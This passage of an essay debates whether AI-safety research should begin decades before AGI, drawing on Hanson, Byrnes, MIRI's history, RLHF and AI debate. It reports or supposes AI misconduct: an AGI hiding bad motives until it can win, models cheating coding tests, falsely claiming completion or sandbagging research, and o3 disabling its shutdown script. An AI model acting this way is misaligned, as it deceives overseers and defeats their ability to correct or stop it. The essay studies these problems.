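Dileep George, a Google DeepMind researcher who works on AI and neuroscience, expects that if AI causes problems as it gradually develops, people will notice and adapt. Byrnes disagrees, although both men expect AGI to be brain-like and not a descendant of today's large language models. Byrnes says AGI could be decades away for all he knows.

Byrnes's first answer is that people often fail to solve problems that are both obvious and severe. Early in 2020, when covid cases were rising along a predictable exponential curve, commentators mocked the worry by comparing the few deaths so far with flu deaths. American officials stopped scientists from testing people for the virus. Byrnes admits he picked his examples to suit his case, and claims only that George's expectation needs evidence.

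The same pandemic is also evidence for George's view. Money and people did move once the danger was plain. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and by December regulators had approved vaccines, far faster than for any earlier disease. But this late effort worked well partly because researchers had spent years studying messenger RNA and the spike proteins of related coronaviruses before anyone knew about covid.

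Byrnes also expects the warning to be short. George believes he is laying the foundations of AGI now, yet hardly any AI researchers follow his work, let alone politicians. Byrnes thinks people will take notice only when a new algorithm clearly beats language models at language, or controls robots far better than anything else. By then, only a couple of years might remain, or no time at all. Companies could run the new algorithm on chips and software they had already bought for older algorithms. Byrnes guesses the chips existing by then could support tens or hundreds of millions of AGIs working at human speed.

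Even an attentive public might see little to worry about. Army officers planning a coup usually act loyal until they expect to win, rather than making weak attempts first. Byrnes thinks a capable AGI with bad motives would behave the same way, so the danger could grow for years without visibly worse behaviour. Hanson's taxi firm would notice an AI that did its job badly, but not one that did it well while waiting for its chance.

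Byrnes's guess of a couple of years' warning is reasonable if AGI comes from a small group working on an unfashionable idea. It deserves less weight if AGI grows out of the systems that millions of people already use, because outsiders can measure those at every stage. METR's time horizons, for example, go back to models from 2019. People who expect AGI to be thirty years away often think that today's methods will fail and that something new will replace them, so they should take the short warning more seriously than people who expect today's models to become AGI.

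### The missing alarm

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no sign short of a working AGI would persuade everyone that the time to act had come. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when seated with two actors who pretended not to care. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

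Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wanted to look foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave the building when it rings because they know everyone else has heard it too. He expected the signs of AGI to be like the smoke, in that sensible people could always explain them away.

Even the leading experts may not know how close they are to a breakthrough. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, three years before he did it. Like Rutherford's "moonshine", these anecdotes can't show how often experts make such mistakes. Recent AI forecasts have mostly been too slow, which gives some further support.

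Yudkowsky also predicted that the heads of major AI groups would still be dismissing the danger when AGI was almost ready. He seems to have been wrong about many of them. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Some safety work may also not need universal agreement. A single rich funder can pay for a laboratory's worth of alignment research while everyone else is still arguing, just as one person in a smoky building can call the fire brigade. A treaty between governments needs wider agreement, because countries that see no danger can refuse to sign. The lack of an agreed alarm is therefore a stronger reason to start early on international rules than on research.

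Anyone who plans to wait needs to say what they are waiting for. In the comments on Dai's post, one person asked Hanson's side what sign would show that it was time to start, and another replied that people in the industry would notice problems and start work. A third said that some people at DeepMind and OpenAI had already done so. Hanson did not believe those who said they saw signs of AGI, and added that people who work in a field nearly always ask for more money for it. Dai answered that Christiano could earn more elsewhere and was paying for other people's research himself.

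Hanson's suspicion is reasonable, but it is a problem for his own plan. The few people he wants to keep watch would also work in the field, so everyone else would have the same reason to doubt them when they said AGI was close.

Waiting can also become a habit. Yudkowsky noticed that people who planned to donate to his institute "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, saw the same risk in Altman's promise that OpenAI would change its plans if releasing new models became too dangerous. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), he compared OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping but promises to do everything right at some later date. He feared that such a company would keep waiting for a final proof that never arrives.

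Yudkowsky's remedy is that people who want to wait should spend a couple of hours every six months writing the best plan they can for aligning AGI, and publish it even if it is bad.

### Two forty-year forecasts

Suppose AGI is forty years away, and clear warning comes either fifteen years or one year before it arrives. As in the earlier example, the safety research would take 10 years with probability 0.5, 25 years with probability 0.3 and 50 years with probability 0.2, at today's pace. One group starts now, and another waits for the warning.

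Hanson and Christiano would say that work after the warning is worth more, so suppose each year of it is worth k of today's years. If the warning lasts W years, the group that waits does the equivalent of kW years of work. The group that starts now does that much too, plus 40 − W years of work before the warning.

| Warning | Value of a later year (k) | Chance of finishing, starting now | Chance of finishing, waiting | Cost of waiting |
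|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 15 years | 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 15 years | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 year | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 year | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Hanson is right if there are fifteen years of warning and each later year of work is worth ten early ones. The waiting group then does the equivalent of 150 years' work and always finishes, so the early group's 25 years of work were unnecessary. With one year of warning, the same tenfold gain gives the waiting group only ten years' worth of work, which is enough half the time, and a twofold gain is never enough.

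A later date for AGI doesn't help the group that waits for a warning. If AGI were eighty years away instead of forty and the warning still lasted one year, that group's chance with a tenfold gain would remain 0.5, while the early group's would rise to 1.

A warning also helps only once people respond to it. If funders and governments took a year to agree that the sign was real, the one-year warning would be useless. Byrnes worries that agreement could be slow, and if AI developers needed another twenty years to adopt the results, the waiting group would fail in both worlds, however good its research.

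Most people will not know how much warning to expect. Someone might think that a year of work done later is worth ten years of work done now, and that there is a 20% chance of only one year's warning. Waiting would lower the chance of success by 30 percentage points in that case, or by 6 points overall (0.2 × 0.3). If failure could mean human extinction, a 6-point loss would justify much more than a few people keeping watch, although Hanson thinks a small chance deserves a small budget.

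### What the signs have changed so far

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed many people that AI was advancing quickly, and some governments responded. Britain opened an AI Safety Institute a year later. European lawmakers added duties for makers of general-purpose AI models to a planned AI law, and these duties began to apply in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. That speed gives some support to Hanson and George's position, but the lawmakers had a head start because the European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021 for other reasons.

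Governments can also loosen their oversight while AI improves. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. A month later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus. These reversals were political choices and don't show that officials had missed the signs. But anyone who waits for governments to respond to a warning is relying on whoever is in power at the time to act.

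Building up a group of experts has taken longer than writing rules. AI governance took about a decade to grow into a field, and its founders began years before ChatGPT was released. If they had waited until then, governments looking for advice in 2023 would have found far fewer experts to ask.

By 2026 many forecasters thought AGI was only a few years away, but there was still no agreement that it was time to act. The post *The basic argument for AI safety* said that superintelligence had at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. In January a commenter replied that there was "little to no evidence" that it was possible in the near future, and put the chance for any single decade at far below 1%. Within the industry, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that without careful guidance AI could wipe out humanity, while leading investors in OpenAI call such fears misplaced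 and argue that slowing down would cause needless suffering.

People disagree about how close AGI is partly because they watch different signs. In 2019 Hanson looked at how many jobs automation was displacing and saw a steady trend, which suggested that AGI was a long way off. Anyone who still relies on that measure can point out that AI has had no large effect on total employment or output so far. Someone who watches mathematics or software has seen forecasts turn out wrong by decades. METR's public measurements help, but they have become less precise as the models have improved.

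Hanson wanted to wait until people could see in detail how AI systems do "concrete tasks where loss of control matters". Researchers can now study systems that write software and act on their own, so much of that wait is over for AI of today's kind. Hanson's case for waiting is stronger for people who expect AGI in thirty years from a quite different design, because they still lack those details. But they are also the most likely to get the short warning that Byrnes describes.

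## Can more people, money or AI researchers later make up for lost years?

Hanson's plan to wait works only if people who start late can catch up. In the discussion under *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, he said that solving problems is "mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted". He granted that some problems take a certain amount of time regardless of resources, but didn't think alignment was one of them.

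Another commenter thought alignment was more like inventing general relativity or proving the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes that took mathematicians about a century to prove. Fifty mediocre physicists couldn't have done Einstein's work, and even fifty physicists as good as he was wouldn't have done it fifty times as fast. If progress is limited by talent, an early start allows more time for exceptional people to turn up and choose the problem. It also helps if each idea depends on the one before it, because the sequence starts sooner.

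Both examples took years, though fewer than thirty on one way of counting. Einstein had the idea that led to general relativity in 1907 and published the finished equations in November 1915. Richard Hamilton introduced the method behind the proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 1982, and Grigori Perelman completed the proof in 2002 and 2003. But Einstein also needed a geometry of curved space that Bernhard Riemann had outlined in 1854, and counting from then gives 61 years. Anyone who estimates a lead time for alignment from such examples has to decide how much of the groundwork already exists.

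Ord considered serial depth a real reason to do some research before the last possible year, but it was the effect he was least certain of. The examples he knew from business had time scales of a couple of years at most, and he thought an early starter might spend the extra years on the wrong problem. If alignment is like those business projects, someone who expects AGI in thirty years can put off most of the research for many years. But companies mostly take on projects they know how to finish, and nobody knows how to finish alignment, so the business examples probably understate how long the sequence of research steps is.

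### The part that a crowd cannot hurry

A simple formula separates the work that extra people can speed up from the work that they can't:

years needed = s + p/N

Here s is the number of years taken by steps that must come one after another, p is the work that people can divide, in researcher-years, and N is the number of researchers. Computer engineers use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much extra processors speed up a program.

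Suppose the steps that must be done in sequence take 8 years, and the work that can be divided among researchers takes another 200 researcher-years. Ten researchers would then need 28 years, a hundred would need 10, and a thousand would need 8.2. No team, however large, could finish in less than 8 years, so Hanson would be right only about the 200 researcher-years.

If clear warning came five years before AGI, researchers hired at that point couldn't finish in time, however many there were, unless somebody had already completed at least three years of the sequence. A small group could do that early work. If ten people worked through the whole sequence early, 200 newcomers could do the divisible work in a year. A long sequence would be a reason for the few people Hanson wants to keep watch to do research as well.

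The formula overestimates how much large groups can do, because it assumes that researchers never slow each other down. Frederick Brooks managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s and concluded, in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced programmers have to stop work to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. The number of pairs who may need to communicate rises from 45 in a group of ten to 4,950 in a group of a hundred.

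Suppose each researcher on the project adds about a week of delay, or 0.02 years. The time needed becomes s + p/N + 0.02N. With the same s and p, a team of a hundred is fastest, finishing in 12 years. Teams of ten and a thousand take the same time, a little over 28 years.

Brooks called his law an oversimplification, and a research field can divide into groups that hardly speak to each other. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that such a division could help a lot if the solution needs only one breakthrough that a small team can make, as public-key encryption did. If twenty independent teams each have a 5% chance of success in a given year, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds that year. But the teams have to try different things, and people hired in a rush and trained on the same few papers may not.

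Economists disagree about how well research output keeps up with the number of researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that maintaining the regular doubling of transistors per chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had grown about 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity was growing no faster. Teresa Fort and colleagues replied in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025) that patents per researcher at American firms had risen, though patents are an imperfect count of ideas. They suspected that something other than a shortage of ideas was holding growth back.

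Adding researchers to a single problem may still help even if Bloom is right. Each doubling of transistors may simply be harder than the last, which means a larger p in the formula, and more people can still divide the work. Commenters on Dai's post had other explanations for the slowdown that would be worse news for anyone planning to wait. Perhaps only a few very talented and motivated people make much difference, or perhaps researchers in a field a thousand times larger can't find each other's best work. Newcomers also need longer training as a subject becomes more specialised. A funder who believed these explanations would want the few gifted people who care about alignment in any decade to be free to work on it, and would look for better ways to coordinate researchers before the field grows.

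### Faster researchers

AI could shorten the sequence itself, which adding more people cannot do. If AI researchers got through every step ten times as fast, s would fall from 8 years to 0.8. The table leaves out the delays that Brooks worried about.

| Researchers | Years needed, s = 8 | Years needed, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 20.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | 1.0 |

A company can run many copies of an AI system, so a thousand AI researchers is a modest number. They would finish the safety research even with only one year's warning, which would make the case for starting decades early much weaker.

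In late 2026, AI systems settled several mathematical problems of the kind that people had thought nobody could speed up. On 23 November, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper with a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, an old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reports that an internal model found the argument and that computer proof checkers accepted it.

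Two days later, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model constructed spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Perelman's theorem concerns a different question, but in 2019 the commenter could have made the same argument equally well with the four-dimensional one.

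These results are strong evidence that AI can shorten deep theoretical work, since mathematicians had spent decades on each of the problems. They are weaker evidence that AI can shorten a long sequence of steps. If a five-page argument was enough to solve the invariant subspace problem, the hard part may have been finding the right construction among many wrong ones. Independent teams can divide a search like that between them, so Hanson's total resources might have been enough to solve it too. However, the length of a proof is only a rough guide to how much thinking preceded it.

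The AI systems also had a precise statement to prove and decades of human work to learn from, because Leslie Valiant gave the VP and VNP question its exact form in 1979. Nobody has stated alignment as a theorem. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a definition, but not that a definition of "what the user intends" is correct. Researchers who turn a vague question about alignment into an exact one may therefore make it possible for AI to answer it later, which is one way early work could multiply the value of research done by AI.

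### How much faster is research inside AI companies?

Alignment research involves many experiments, so the work of AI companies may be a better guide to it than pure mathematics. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, the company's AI model, led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

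AI that leads a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily make it much faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, in which METR staff studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

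A huge increase in one kind of output may speed up research only modestly, according to a calculation by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model implies that a researcher's output grows by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at 2.5, partly because AI may write wordier code and people may ask for code they barely need. Others at METR disagree with the calculation.

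If code were worthless without a matching amount of other work, even infinitely fast coding could only double a researcher's output, because the half of the job that AI hadn't sped up would set the limit, as s does in the formula.

Experiments need computing power as well as people. Kwa quotes a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed-up of AI research equals the speed-up of its workers to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. Under this rule, doubling the pace of research without more computing power would require people to work about 3.5 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the required speed-up at around 5 times. If alignment experiments followed the same rule, finishing them in a tenth of the time without more computing power would require researchers to work about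 66 times as fast. Work that is mostly thinking would need a smaller speed-up.

AI is also getting better at deciding what to try next, which matters because each decision in a sequence of research steps depends on the results of the last one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its score against the human researcher's choice rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. If this continues, AI will shorten other parts of research as well as the coding.

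### Work that is hard to check

Most of these gains have come on tasks where people can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. The gap may not last, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test as the models improve.

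Some alignment research is easy to check. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that each tried to fix one known fault in a model, such as deception, flattery, or obeying a prompt meant to bypass its safeguards. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours each. But each human had to settle on a single idea, and success was measured on benchmarks chosen in advance. If alignment consists mostly of repairs like these, AI agents could do much of it quickly at a late stage.

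Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the most important part of alignment research is harder to automate. Someone eventually has to judge how likely it is that the next AI system is secretly pursuing an aim of its own. Nobody can safely test this by giving the system a chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply about the system's behaviour when the stakes are real. Human experts make systematic mistakes in such judgements, and an AI trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes they don't notice.

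The evidence can also mislead even when each piece is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next system is safe but share a hidden assumption. To use invented numbers, suppose the system has a 50% chance of scheming, and each paper would certainly be favourable if the system were safe but only half the time if it were scheming. Ten independent favourable papers would lower the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten papers would be favourable whether or not the system was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and a thousand more papers that share the assumption would hardly change it.

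Scientists usually discover such errors through further research. Most physicists in the nineteenth century believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until later experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. But developers who wrongly concluded that a dangerous AGI was safe might not get a chance to correct their mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues reach this conclusion even for AI researchers that aren't trying to deceive anyone. Deliberate sabotage would be harder to deal with. In *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (2025), Johannes Gasteiger and colleagues at Anthropic warned that an AI could deliberately do poor research without making it obvious. Current models already misbehave when set impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that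 it had finished.

Supporters of automated alignment propose building trust in AI agents gradually. In the version that Bowkis and colleagues outline, which draws on 2025 proposals by Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer, people first confirm that one agent isn't scheming. That agent helps them check a slightly more capable successor, which then helps check the next. Keeping the gaps between generations small should make each check manageable. But people have to get the first judgement right without help from a trusted AI, and a later mistake could leave a scheming agent checking its successor.

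Researchers could train AI on easier judgements and hope the skill carries over to harder ones, or break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Neither method is ready, and the second still requires someone to combine uncertain and overlapping evidence. Relying on AI to do alignment research therefore requires people to do some of it first, though not necessarily decades earlier.

AI can already prove theorems and run experiments, so a person who still expects AGI to be thirty years away can expect decades of cheap expert help with exact questions, which is a good reason to postpone them. But this person may think AGI is far off precisely because AI lacks good judgement. If so, AI's help with questions that need judgement will arrive late, perhaps only when AGI does, which makes those questions the worst ones to postpone.

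AI researchers could also bring AGI closer. Capabilities research gets quick, clear feedback from benchmarks, so automation may speed it up more than it speeds up alignment research. Suppose that, at today's pace, AGI is ten years away and the safety research needs eight more. If AI speeds up AGI development tenfold and safety research only threefold, AGI arrives in one year and the safety research takes about 2.7, so it finishes about 20 months after AGI arrives instead of two years before.

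### Laws and treaties

Some of the lead time has little to do with research. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's effects to be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by AI's abilities. AI may discover drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such delays as fixed, and would also look for ways to test drugs faster.

Some international agreements take much longer than others. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit those gases, and it took effect in 1989. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has still not come into force, because several countries whose approval it needs have not ratified it. AI could help draft a treaty on AGI or analyse data from inspections,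 but it can't make a parliament hold a vote or rival governments trust each other.

Fear can make governments hurry. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in under two weeks to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Hanson could fairly cite this as a late rush that worked, though the three governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so the negotiators already knew what they disagreed about. They left out underground tests, for which they had never settled how to check for cheating.

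Suppose an agreement on AGI took 13 years from the first scientific results, as the Montreal Protocol did. A thousand human researchers would need 8.2 years for the research in the earlier example, for a total lead time of 21.2 years. Their AI replacements would need one year, for a total of 14. Research would be about eight times as fast, but the whole process would be only a third shorter. Diplomats could save more time by starting some talks before the research is finished.

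## What happened to safety work that was begun decades ahead?

Nobody has done thirty years of AGI safety work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has probably come closest. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and according to MIRI (2024), the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

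Most of the evidence about early work comes from the 2010s, when most experts thought AGI was decades away. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years. By that forecast, alignment research done between 2014 and 2018 was early work, although some of the people doing it expected AGI sooner. An early project made a difference only if people later used its results and nobody else would have produced them in time.

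### Mathematics for machines that nobody had built

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's research plan in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. They had no AGI to study, so they asked how an ideal reasoner would behave and left the engineering for later.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of AGI to exist before anyone built an AGI, and their model was Claude Shannon's theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows with certainty from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching a tree of every possible move and reply. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers need the idea to understand what their shortcuts approximate.

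One of their problems was how an AI should choose when others can predict its choice. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Standard theory treats the copy's move as fixed, which makes betrayal the better choice, so both copies betray and do badly. But the copy will do whatever the AI does, and nobody had a satisfactory theory that took this into account.

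Soares and Fallenstein also worked on corrigibility, which means letting people correct a system or switch it off. An AI that gets credit only for finishing a task has a reason to stop anyone from reaching the off switch. If its designers give it equal credit for being switched off, it loses that reason, but it has no reason to keep the switch working either. In a 2015 paper with Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, they could not find a rule that met all their requirements.

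Soares and Fallenstein thought this understanding would help whether smarter-than-human systems came "in ten years or in one hundred years". They accepted that their work might prove irrelevant, but called that a risk of any work done in advance. They suspected that people who refused to start were too afraid of wasting effort. This doesn't really answer Hanson, who could reply that the same people might have spent their time on something more useful. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted, much as Hanson does, that a useful theory of safety could come before the technology.

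AI then took a different route from the one the plan would have suited best, a clear case of what Ord called nearsightedness. Engineers made today's language models by gradient descent, a method that adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time until the model makes fewer errors. Nobody designs the resulting reasoning, so there is no obvious place to insert a theory of ideal decisions. MIRI's best-known mathematical result, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, was a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The procedure is far too slow to run on real problems, and no AI company is known to use it.

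In 2017 MIRI began a second programme that involved much more engineering, and kept most of the work private. Its researchers hoped to find a new foundation for AI that did not rely on gradient descent and would be easier to align. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He couldn't tell whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. MIRI spent about $7.4 million on all its activities in 2020.

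Soares's verdict applied to the 2017 programme, which was MIRI's attempt to build something, and some of MIRI's mathematicians carried on with the older theory. The programme did no better than the theory, which counts against the view that MIRI's only mistake was to do theory too early.

Soares said he had lost hope partly because the work was too slow for the time that might remain before AGI. By January 2024 MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it prioritised policy and public communication. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

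MIRI's forecasts help explain the change. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median time to AGI was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, though one researcher answered 52. Someone who expects AGI in 52 years has much less reason to give up on a slow project than someone who expects it in nine. MIRI thought alignment mattered as much as ever, so timelines affected the kind of work it did, but they didn't determine whether it did any.

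MIRI's lack of success is also only weak evidence that the problem is too hard. One commenter on the 2024 announcement guessed that just 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them made the same assumptions, much as physicists once shared a belief in the aether.

MIRI's descriptions of problems have lasted better than the rest of its work. Anthropic discusses corrigibility by name in the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. Researchers already had a name for this problem and a list of solutions that didn't work.

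Researchers would surely have noticed o3 interfering with its own shutdown even without MIRI, and Alan Turing had already discussed switching machines off in 1951. But most of MIRI's mathematics would probably not exist, because Soares and Fallenstein deliberately chose topics that other AI researchers were neglecting. AI companies have had little use for that mathematics so far.

### From a backflip to ChatGPT

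Learning from human preferences has the opposite record, because nearly every chatbot company has used it but someone else might well have invented it.

It is hard to write a formula that scores backflips, but easy to recognise a good one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot moving. People picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. A second program, called a reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that predicted these choices:

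chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, for example, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The robot then practised whatever earned high scores. It learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

Christiano had written in 2015 about the idea now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He thought the simplest ways to align an AI all involved people judging what it did, and he expected the basic version to fail once an AI could do things that people couldn't judge. But Christiano (2023) recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that most researchers thought human judgements were too expensive to use at all, so they had no interest in how the method might fail later. He wanted to get the basic version working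 so that people would turn to the harder one.

Christiano's first attempt with a language model, in mid-2017, didn't look promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first language project in 2019. Christiano says his schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic. In January 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained with human feedback to follow instructions. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* reports that people rated a version with 1.3 billion parameters about as highly as the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed in November, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users within two months.

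About seven years passed between Christiano's first post and a product that millions of people used. That is a long time for a software company but much less than thirty years. It suggests that a safety method can spread quickly when it also makes the product better. A method that costs money and adds nothing customers notice may take much longer.

The method also hasn't solved alignment. It rewards answers that people like, which can teach a model to flatter them, and researchers can't use it to distinguish an honest model from one that has learned to look honest.

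People disagree about whether anyone else would have developed training from human feedback. Computer scientists such as Riad Akrour had published ways to teach robots from human preferences by 2011, without AGI in mind. Christiano argued in the comments on his post that the ChatGPT team, led by John Schulman, would have used human feedback or found something equally good. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He said that no laboratory except Anthropic had built its own version before ChatGPT, and that many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI. He added that Schulman cared about safety too.

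Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some of its first users in February 2023. He thought Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that its behaviour showed how much the method mattered. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about the training. Somebody else would most likely have developed the method within a few years, for commercial reasons. Christiano's work would still have had some value in that case, because having the method sooner gave people more time to study how it goes wrong.

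### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Christiano and his colleagues were already working on the harder problem of supervising systems more capable than any person. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AIs argue about a question in front of a human judge, each trying to win. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than telling one successfully, so that a human judge could supervise such systems.

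Suppose two AIs disagree about the total of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one number. The dishonest AI gives a false total, so when it has to give the total of each half, at least one of its answers must be wrong. The honest AI points to that half, and they divide it again. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check.

Irving and his co-authors used the same idea to prove that, with ideal players, a judge with limited time could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. Mathematicians believe this class is much larger than NP, the class of problems for which a judge could check one adviser's written answer. In their first experiment, the judge was a weak program that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It recognised 59% of digits when the pixels were random, and 89% when two AIs took turns revealing pixels to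 support rival answers.

Two related proposals, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, appeared the same year. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts and gives each part to a copy of an AI. The AI then learns to produce the combined answer on its own, and the person uses the improved version to tackle harder questions. Recursive reward modelling uses AI assistants to help people judge another AI's work. Christiano says debate and recursive reward modelling build directly on learning from human feedback, so at least one piece of early work led to another.

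It took several years to test debate on people. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that human judges who could not read a story answered 88% of questions about it correctly after watching two language models debate, compared with 60% without help. But Beth Barnes and Christiano had found a serious weakness in 2020. A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that the honest debater knows it must be wrong somewhere but can't find the mistake. This can easily happen with a long scientific argument, though not with a list of numbers.

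In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way round this. One AI breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other gives a probability for each, and the first must say which probabilities are too high or too low. The second AI no longer has to find the mistake. They proved that honesty is then a winning strategy, as long as tiny changes in the probabilities don't drastically change the conclusion. Nobody knows how many real arguments meet that condition.

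Also in 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how supervision fails as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, and rated the models the way chess players are rated. At a gap of 400 points, which in chess means the weaker player scores about one point in every eleven games, the supervisor succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and no more than 14% of the time in the other three games. Even in debate, the supervisor failed about half the time, which is too often to rely on it safely.

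Eight years of work on debate have produced a better theory and some encouraging experiments. But in 2026 Bowkis and colleagues still thought such methods weren't ready, and no company is known to depend on debate to keep an advanced model safe.

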